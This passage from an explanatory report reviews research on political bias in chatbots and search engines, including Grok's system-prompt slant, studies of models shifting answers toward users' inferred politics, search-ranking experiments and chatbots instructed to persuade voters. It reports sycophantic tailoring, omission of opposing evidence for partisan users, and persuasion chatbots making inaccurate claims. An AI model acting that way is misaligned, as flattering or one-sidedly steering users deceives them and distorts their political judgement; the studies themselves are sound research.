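Raters work from company rules on contested topics as well as their own taste. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, whose section on politics has the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic calls its rules a constitution and publishes scores for how even-handed its models are. To test for bias, OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts with five slants, and Anthropic asks its models to argue opposing positions on paired prompts. Timoneda notes that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's statement on even-handedness covers how to treat a user whose politics the model has inferred.

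Political pressure can push companies towards similar rules. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic published studies defending their models' neutrality within weeks of each other, while President Trump was campaigning against "woke AI". Companies under different pressures may settle on different defaults. Chinese regulations, for instance, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

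Finally, a company can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and can change it without retraining the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses Grok to add context to other people's posts, and showed how much a single line of the prompt can matter. X has published the feature's instructions, which include four guidelines on what makes a good response.

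The researchers took 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion, and had Grok explain each one five times. Each explanation contained three claims, and another model sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance. Of the claims about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, more than half backed the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post against abortion than one in favour of abortion rights.

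They then removed the guidelines one at a time. Most of the tilt came from the third, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for being unafraid to offend). Adding it to the other three increased the gap by 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant. The test covers one issue and 78 posts, but it gives unusually clear evidence of cause because only the guideline changed. Outsiders could run it only because X had published the instructions.

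### How answers change with the user

The results so far come from models that knew little about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel also repeated their questionnaires with an added sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan Pew items, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

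They suspect that the models already treat an anonymous user as left-leaning. When they asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but a model's account of its own answers may not reflect how it produced them. Another possible explanation is that the models themselves lean left, which would also give them more room to move right. In either case, an anonymous user gets the left-leaning answer, at least on a questionnaire.

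A user's declared party could affect a chatbot's answer because it reveals an opinion or because the model stereotypes the group. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy. Some requests described the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", but gave no opinion. Others gave a first-person opinion with no hint of identity, and the rest included both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

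All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's type, even though the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between replies to right-wing and left-wing types ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. When the user did state an opinion, most models moved towards it, by up to 10.3 points for Llama 3.3, but the models that moved most were mostly not those that shifted most with user type. Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the stated opinion, so an audit that tested only stated opinions would have rated it as resistant to flattery.

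When users gave both signals, the shift was close to the larger of the two separate shifts rather than their sum. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the models' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 replies.

Users can reveal their politics through their choice of words without meaning to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built POLI-SHIFT, a set of test questions on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked ten models the same question in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The answers moved an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side whose words the question used. They moved 1.14 points when the question included one side's assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services. However,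 those questions differed in more than a few words, so the models may partly have been agreeing with the assumption itself.

The change in vocabulary alone reversed the model's position in 16.9% of cases for the seven models with public weights, and in 4.2% for three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About four fifths of the reversals in the second group came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna when it had to pick from a list of options. When the three models answered in their own words, they reversed position in 1.2% of cases. People usually ask chatbots for a written answer, so the 1.2% figure probably better reflects what users of the big products see.

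Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models a short biography of the user. The answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. These results come from English-speaking countries, but La Banca (2026) describes a Brazilian study that also found models mirroring users' declared politics.

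In real use, people tend to reveal themselves over several messages. Timoneda scripted 7,500 conversations in which a user chatted about a topic, gradually disclosed a view, asked the chatbot for its own position and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows how six systems responded on abortion, on the same 0 to 10 scale as before. An answer that set out both sides without choosing counts as declining.

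| System | Answers that declined to take a side | Lowest and highest average position, across types of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Moderate, but few answers |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

Every system that took a position varied it with the user. GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a side in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Counting refusals as a score of 5 would make several of these systems look neutral on average and hide these differences.

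Declining to take a side at the end of a conversation doesn't undo the slant of a chatbot's earlier replies. While users were still explaining their views, the average score of DeepSeek's replies had already moved to 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

The pattern can also change when a company updates its product. Five months earlier, Timoneda had run the same script on the older Grok 3, whose answers agreed with both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions averaged 5.1 and 4.7, so an audit that checked only the average would have found little change.

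In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a separate model play users with five political outlooks, from populist right to anti-establishment left. These users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user.

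But Bisbee and colleagues instructed the simulated users to debate the chatbot and persuade it, stopping only when it agreed or seemed unlikely ever to agree. Most people who ask about vaccines don't do this. The 60% to 90% figure applies to determined partisans, and it probably overstates how much a chatbot's answers change for ordinary users.

### What stays fixed and how much moves

Where the evidence or the moral verdict is settled, chatbots give roughly the same account to users who disagree. In Timoneda's conversations, all six systems condemned Nazism even to a sympathetic user. On a climate change scale where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral scored above 9.8 with both strong sceptics and strong believers. The systems were able to adapt to their users, since every one agreed with its users about pineapple on pizza.

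Grok was the exception. Its answers on climate change averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is.

On disputed questions, facts and opinions are harder to separate, because a chatbot can tailor an answer by leaving facts out. In the study by Fu and colleagues, every user asked about the same news item, which contained evidence for both sides. When the model had no information about the user's views, 9% of replies omitted one side's facts or arguments. This rose to 20% when the model had the user's political type, 28% when the user stated an opinion and 39% when it had both. Two users could therefore each get an accurate reply but see different evidence. Wright and colleagues didn't vary the user's politics, so their scores leave out any diversity that tailoring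 adds. That diversity would come from showing each user less of the other side.

The formula from the previous section can be used to estimate how much tailoring weakens convergence. In it, *s* is how far the reply moves from the default position towards the user's own. If the strongest conservatives and liberals stand at 0 and 10 on the abortion scale, the 3.6-point gap between GPT-5.5's replies to them makes *s* about 0.36. If a reply counts for 20% of a person's new opinion, as Burn-Murdoch assumed, the spread of opinion would fall by 13%, compared with 20% without tailoring. If real partisans stand closer together than 0 and 10, *s* is higher and the fall is smaller. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 would slow convergence on abortion without reversing it. The formula doesn't really apply to the systems that mostly decline to take a side, because their answers offer no single position to move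 towards. Their users do share a framing of the dispute, including which two sides it has.

These calculations assume that every user's politics are evident to the chatbot. Zu found that users expressed a stance of their own in only 8.2% of political conversations in the largest collection, which is the closest available figure for how often this is true. If chatbots tailored their replies to a random 8% of users and gave everyone else the default, the spread in the example would still fall by about 19%.

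8% is probably too low an estimate of how many users reveal their views. A question about "illegal immigrants" takes no stance, but its wording hints at the user's politics, as may earlier conversations that the chatbot remembers. Users who reveal their views are also probably more partisan than average, so tailoring answers to them would preserve more of the spread of opinion than tailoring answers to a random 8% of users.

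Companies can also decide how much their chatbots adapt to each user. Sarah Cen, one of the MIT researchers who tracked models' answers during the 2024 US election, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Everyone would then begin with the same account, whatever information the chatbot had stored about them.

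## What did experiments on biased search results show?

In most countries Google handles nearly all searches, so people were learning about disputes from a single dominant product long before chatbots. Researchers have therefore had years to study how such a product affects opinion. The best-known experiments found very large effects, but the effects are smaller in conditions closer to an actual election.

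### The search engine manipulation effect

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, of the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, published five experiments on whether the order of search results can change votes. They called the influence they found the "search engine manipulation effect". Epstein later attached the paper to his US Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023).

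Researchers built a mock search engine, Kadoodle, with 30 real search results about Australia's 2010 election, six to a page. Participants read short biographies of the two candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then searched for up to 15 minutes and answered again. All participants could open the same 30 results, but the order differed by group. One group saw the results from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

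The first three experiments each had 102 participants in San Diego. In two of them, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one near the bottom, so that the first page included something good about the other candidate. A fourth experiment used the stronger of these two disguises online with 2,100 Americans. For the fifth, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election and showed them results favouring Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

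Epstein and Robertson summarised the results with a measure they called vote manipulation power (VMP). If *x* people in the groups with biased results supported the favoured candidate before searching and *x′* did so afterwards, then

VMP = (*x′* − *x*)/*x*.

In the first experiment, 34 people saw pro-Gillard results, and the number of them supporting her rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw pro-Abbott results, and the number supporting him rose from 23 to 24. In total, the number of people supporting the candidate favoured by their results rose from 31 (*x*) to 46 (*x′*), so VMP is 15/31, or 48%. As a share of these 68 people, that is a rise from 46% to 68%, or 22 percentage points.

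The percentage increase in support depends heavily on how many supporters a candidate starts with. In India, Gandhi and Modi each gained about 4 percentage points among people who saw results favouring them. But Gandhi's support rose by 25%, from 115 to 144 of 709 people, while Modi's rose by 7%, from 430 to 462 of 753.

| Experiment | People shown biased results | VMP | Gain in percentage points | Showed no awareness of the bias |
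|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22 | 75% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 63.3% | 28 | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 36.7% | 16 | 100% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 | 91% |
| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 | 99.5% |

The last column probably overstates how well the bias was hidden. To avoid leading questions, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, and counted someone as aware only if they then described a bias. They concede that this misses some who noticed. In the online experiment, the few Americans who did notice moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest (a VMP of 45% against 36%). Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take the bias as a sign that the candidate is better.

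All of these figures measure the average shift in opinion, not whether views converged. In the pro-Gillard group of the first experiment, a split of 8 to 26 became 22 to 12. Opinion moved a long way, but the group ended up more evenly divided.

### From a laboratory to an election

In *Watching the watchers*, Katharina Zweig objects that VMP combines the groups by adding up their shifts towards rival candidates, although a real search engine would favour only one of them. She calculates that the favoured candidate in India gained between 2% and 4% of all participants. Epstein and Robertson describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, but in their two-candidate experiments VMP is about twice that proportion.

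Zweig also rejects the formula they use to estimate how large a winning margin a search engine could overturn:

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP,

where *i* is the share of voters with internet access and *u* is the share of those who are undecided. Here her criticism seems to go too far. If undecided voters start evenly split and 19 in 100 move from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 38 in 100, which is close to the VMP of 37%. The formula works for a two-candidate race, as long as the numbers put into it are realistic.

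Epstein and Robertson's argument is weaker where it assumes that a vote manipulation power (VMP) of at least 20% would be easy to reach in a real election. In India they measured 10.6%. They got 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, arguing that a search engine could learn not to show such people biased results. Removing people because they moved the wrong way would produce an apparent effect even if everyone had changed their vote at random. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from moderate Republicans in the American online sample, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Zweig compares searching through so many groups to throwing a die until a run of sixes turns up.

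If 60% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the vote manipulation power (VMP) is 20%, the formula gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. With the VMP from India, it gives about 0.6. Even these margins assume that every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates and responds equally strongly. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* also questions this assumption.

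The American participants knew little about the candidates, which explains much of the difference between their results and the Indian ones. The online American sample rated their familiarity with Gillard and Abbott at 1.9 out of 10, so a few minutes on Kadoodle supplied most of what they knew about either. Those who knew more were about half as easy to sway. In India, average familiarity was around 8, and participants were living through a campaign, with its speeches, advertisements and family arguments. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, recounts how sociologists since the 1950s, beginning with Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, have found that people take their political opinions mainly from those around them and only indirectly from the media. An experiment in which people use a mock search engine alone in one sitting leaves out most of these influences.

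The Indian experiment is therefore the best guide of the five to real elections, but it still measured votes minutes after a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may fade within hours. They also speculate that weeks of biased results would strengthen it, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger and larger shifts. In a real campaign, however, voters would repeatedly hear from the other side too. For comparison, Epstein and Robertson cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in American television markets moved 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates.

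The experiments show how a biased ranking could affect people who read it, but not that Google's rankings favoured election winners. They therefore do not support Epstein's claim in ProMarket that Google has probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections.

The effect extends beyond unfamiliar politicians. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment on three issues with 1,137 Americans. The issues were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Support for the view that the results favoured rose by between 18% and 31%. On artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, an increase of 25%, or 12.6 percentage points. But the experiment included only people without strong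 beliefs about the issue. Draws, whose experiment follows, cites earlier work showing that people with strong opinions change less when they search. A biased ranking would then mostly move people in the middle, who contribute least to the variation in opinion.

### Does the order matter, or only what people read?

Someone who reads a biased ranking from the top mostly sees one side. They might adopt that side because they read more of it, or because they give extra weight to whatever comes first. Which explanation is right matters for chatbots, because they present a text rather than a ranking.

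Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (*This Is Not What We Ordered*, 2021) tried to separate the two explanations. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a list of ten results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, with five results on each side. The most biased lists put all five results for one side first, and the least biased lists mixed the two sides. If order matters by itself, people should have changed their minds more after reading the more biased lists.

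Seventy percent of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the change was about the same whichever list of results they saw. The data were about 8.6 times as likely if the order of the results had no effect as if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, participants tended to adopt the view supported by most of the results they had examined.

However, the main test measured the size of each person's change in opinion, not its direction. Suppose the mixed list moved half its readers up a point and half down a point, while the most biased list moved everyone a point towards the favoured side. The average size of the change would be the same, and the test would miss the effect. Also, more than half of the participants answered the same question, whether obesity is a disease. So the result makes it more likely that the order of results affects opinion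 mainly by determining what people read, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of the order itself.

Experiments on warnings support the same conclusion. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the voting experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. VMP was 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with a banner showing which candidate the results favoured, and 13.8% when a label beside each result also showed whom that result favoured. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, where results favouring the other candidate appeared. Only a list that alternated between the candidates eliminated the effect.

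These warnings specified the direction of the bias. A general notice that results may be misleading would probably be less effective. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of searches about vaccination in which generic warnings had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless factual information came with them. A chatbot's standard reminder that it can make mistakes is closer to a generic warning.

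### What people see and choose on Google

In the experiments above, researchers chose which side came first in the search results. Robertson and a team that included David Lazer and Christo Wilson later recorded what Google showed people during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Northeastern University reports totals of 102,114 search results for 275 participants in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 participants in 2020.

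People's politics had only a small and inconsistent relationship with the partisan and unreliable sources in their Google results, but a more consistent one with the results they chose to follow. Strong partisans on both sides read much more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google*. They reached much of the unreliable news by going straight to sites they already liked or by following links from elsewhere. This is evidence about sources, not opinions, but it suggests that Google gave Democrats and Republicans fairly similar lists and that they differed more in what they chose to read.

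Similar lists do not guarantee good information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles, some of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. In the first of five experiments, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves. The effect was about the same three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear.

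In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' Google results. The harm was concentrated among people whose results included low-quality sources. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects that unreliable sites have covered and reliable ones have not. Unreliable publishers copy one another and use distinctive phrases, so a reader who searches for one of those phrases may find several sites that seem to confirm the story.

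This is compatible with what Robertson's team found, since Google can show little unreliable news on average and still return poor results for a new rumour. Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching than before. But the same voids can affect chatbots that search the web, as the Ballot Brief's success in answers about the US election suggests.

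### When the list becomes one answer

Google showed Robertson's participants similar lists of results, but they diverged when they chose what to read. People who search pick from ten headlines, and their politics influence the choice. A chatbot removes this step by giving users one text with the selection already made. If the default answers are alike, chatbot users may end up reading more similar material than Google's users do.

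Omissions are also harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than in a list of search results. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, people opened an average of 2.3 links but could see the titles and summaries of all ten. Someone using Kadoodle could find pages supporting the other candidate by clicking through to later results. A chatbot's answer has no later pages, and a user has to think of an omitted argument before asking about it. Badouard reports that, in laboratory studies, chatbots influence people mostly through how they select and present information.

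But a single chatbot answer can also present both sides to every reader, much as the alternating list did. The Washington Post's test showed that chatbots differ in how often they do this. Based on the search experiments, a one-sided answer should shift opinion more than a balanced one, at least among undecided people.

AI summaries at the top of a results page combine a single answer with a list of results below it. Search engines showed short answers in a box above the results before they added AI summaries, and *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes the single answer as a "powerful new form of influence". The experimenters tested this influence with biased answer boxes and a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

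Chatbot users regain some choice through the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) examined this in an early comparison of chatbots with web search. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt and write a short essay. Forty people used a conventional search page. The others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, which gave half of them links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

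People asked the chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked web search. For example, a supporter of sanctuary cities might ask about the benefits of funding them but never about the drawbacks. Among people using web search, the share of queries that favoured their existing view was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share that went against it. The gap was 15 points with the chatbot and 16 when it gave its sources. Since people asked about 3.5 questions each, a gap of 15 or 16 points is roughly half a question per person.

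Participants' opinions barely changed. On a six-point scale, the average shift towards a person's original side was 0.03 with web search, 0.08 with the chatbot and −0.08 with the chatbot that gave sources. These differences were not statistically significant. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups.

The researchers did find a difference when they showed everyone two new articles, one for each side. On a five-point scale, web searchers agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. For chatbot users, the gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points. This could mean the chatbot made people less receptive to the other side without changing their stated position. But each group had fewer than 41 people, and the researchers had not measured these reactions beforehand, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed from the start.

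The comparison may also exaggerate how much the chat format matters. The web search used an algorithm that matches words by their sound, which is much cruder than Google. People may have typed plain keywords because full questions didn't work well. But the neutral chatbot probably limited the harm from one-sided questions, because it answered them from a balanced set of documents.

In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave some of the chatbots an opinion. Users asked even more one-sided questions when the chatbot's opinion matched their own. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues showed that commercial chatbots already lean towards the vocabulary and assumptions of a question, so one-sided questions and agreeable answers could reinforce each other over a long conversation.

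## How far can a chatbot instructed to persuade move opinions?

Kadoodle could only change which pages people read first, but a chatbot can also argue, answer objections and keep supplying reasons. Researchers have instructed chatbots to persuade people and measured their opinions before and after the conversation. The effects range from an average of one or two points out of 100 in a US presidential race to about 9 points on British policy issues.

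### Conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories gave the first sign that conversations with a chatbot could change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published by Thomas Costello and colleagues in 2024, believers discussed their theory with a chatbot that answered with evidence. Their belief fell and stayed lower afterwards. Many psychologists had previously thought that evidence barely affects people who believe conspiracy theories.

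*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published peer-review exchange for an election study, cites a follow-up that attributed the persuasive effect to the facts the chatbot presented. It also cites experiments in which people changed their minds about as much when they thought the arguments came from a human. This suggests that people were responding to the arguments and not to a belief that machines are impartial. But the method can also work when the conclusion is false, since chatbots in Costello's 2026 experiment also talked people into conspiracy theories.

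### Three elections and a ballot measure

Opinions about presidential candidates seem about as hard to change as conspiracy beliefs. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change voters' opinions of candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and said which policy or personal quality mattered most to them. They then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot and rated their preference again. The chatbot promoted Harris to a random half of them and Trump to the rest. The researchers told the chatbot how each person planned to vote and instructed it to be respectful and fact-based.

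*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that participants were told the AI was neutral, but a 2025 Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence*, says they knew the AI would try to persuade them. If participants thought it was neutral, they may have been less guarded than they would be with a campaign's chatbot.

After the conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The two chatbots argued for opposing candidates, so each moved the average person by less than 2.9 points. The gap was about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 2 points when it was about the candidates' personal qualities.

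Most of the movement came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in conversations about policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters shifted more, but the study's regression tables support AIhub's account. The gap between the two chatbots' effects was about 3.7 points for people one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and 2.1 points for those equally far to the Harris side.

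The pro-Harris chatbot also raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote. The researchers had told the chatbots to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but this had no significant effect.

The effects were much larger elsewhere:

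| Contest | Participants | Gap between the opposing chatbots | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Carney or Poilievre, Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki, Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Legal psychedelics, Massachusetts (people without extreme views) | 193 | 22.7 | Not tested |

In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved the average person about 5 points towards its candidate. Among people who had planned to vote for the other candidate, vote choice changed by roughly 10 percentage points.

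The Massachusetts experiment concerned a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People with strong views heard only the opposing case. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. The change was mostly limited to psychedelics, since neither group's opinion on legalising cannabis changed significantly.

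Lin and colleagues suggest that the effects were smallest in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump. The search experiments also had their smallest effect among Indian voters, who knew the candidates well. If this is right, a chatbot has the most influence on questions that people have never thought much about, such as a local ballot measure.

### Facts matter more than tailoring

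In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The instruction reduced the gap between the opposing chatbots by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Under this instruction, the chatbot promoting Karol Nawrocki moved his supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but one referee pointed out that besides removing facts, the instruction forbade the chatbot to use rationality or critical thinking, which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbot may have become less persuasive partly because it argued badly in general.

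Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to each person made no significant difference to how persuasive they were. Broadly appealing arguments worked about as well in these experiments. This matters for convergence of opinion, because if persuasion depended on tailoring, giving everyone the same answer would move few people.

In all three countries, chatbots promoting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. The inaccuracies did not make them more persuasive. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the inaccuracies reflect imbalances in what the models have learned.

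### What remained after a month

In the American experiment, 84% of participants answered a second survey an average of 41 days later. Lin and colleagues concluded that about a third of the original effect remained. If *t*₀ is a person's rating before the conversation, *t*₁ the rating just after it and *t*₂ the rating at follow-up, they estimated

*t*₂ − *t*₀ = *a* + *b*(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + *ct*₀.

*b* measures how much of the change lasted, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. It was 0.34, or 0.25 assuming that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original opinion.

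With this method, *b* could be well above zero even if the conversation had no lasting effect. Since the equation already includes *t*₀, *b* measures how much the second rating helps to predict the third once we know the first. People don't place a slider in exactly the same spot each time, so two ratings predict a third better than one does. The simulations that Lin and colleagues used to defend the method leave out this random error in the first two ratings.

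Comparing the two groups directly is safer. At follow-up, the gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots was 26% of its original size, or about three quarters of a point, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably, so this result doesn't show that the effect had vanished. The British experiments provide better evidence that some of the effect lasts.

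### The British experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

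Conversations moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the effect. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't require back-and-forth, and a person who reads only one slanted answer may still be influenced.

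Hackenburg and colleagues then examined what makes a model more persuasive. Larger models, trained with more computing power, did better. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, but other changes mattered more:

- **Further training by the developer.** Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.
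- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the gain was only 0.6 points.
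- **Instructions.** Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the basic instruction.
- **Tailoring.** Giving the model information about the user added 0.4 points.

The methods that worked best also tended to make the chatbot include more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. This is partly a correlation, since telling a chatbot to use evidence also changes its tone and the structure of its arguments. But removing facts reduced persuasion in Canada and Poland, which makes a causal effect more likely.

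A model can produce checkable claims much faster than a person, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it has done so in written conversation.

### The loss of accuracy

The researchers had another model check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. The more persuasive methods usually reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Overall, its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

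David Rand, who worked on both the election study and the British one, told Science News that a model that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones. The data fit this explanation better than the idea that lies are more convincing. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, false claims had no persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

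According to estimates from a statistical model, a chatbot that combined the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Why everyday answers probably do less

These results are best read as upper limits on what one ordinary chatbot answer does to opinion. The researchers paid people to take part, so participants read arguments they might have skipped at home. They also heard only one side. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign, people encounter many contrasting messages and can ignore the ones they dislike.

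Instructing a chatbot to persuade also greatly changes what people read. The chatbot selects facts that support one conclusion, whereas many default answers present both sides, and the opposing arguments may largely cancel each other out.

The experiments also help test Burn-Murdoch's assumption that a chatbot's reply counts for 20% of a person's final opinion. If someone starts at 50 and the chatbot argues for a position at 100, a shift of 9.4 points, the British average, is 19% of the distance, so his figure is reasonable for policy issues when the chatbot is trying to persuade. But if a Trump voter starts at 90 and a chatbot argues for Harris at 0, a shift of 3.9 points is only 4% of the distance. A weight of 20% therefore seems too high for well-known candidates, even under favourable conditions, and probably for ordinary answers on most subjects.

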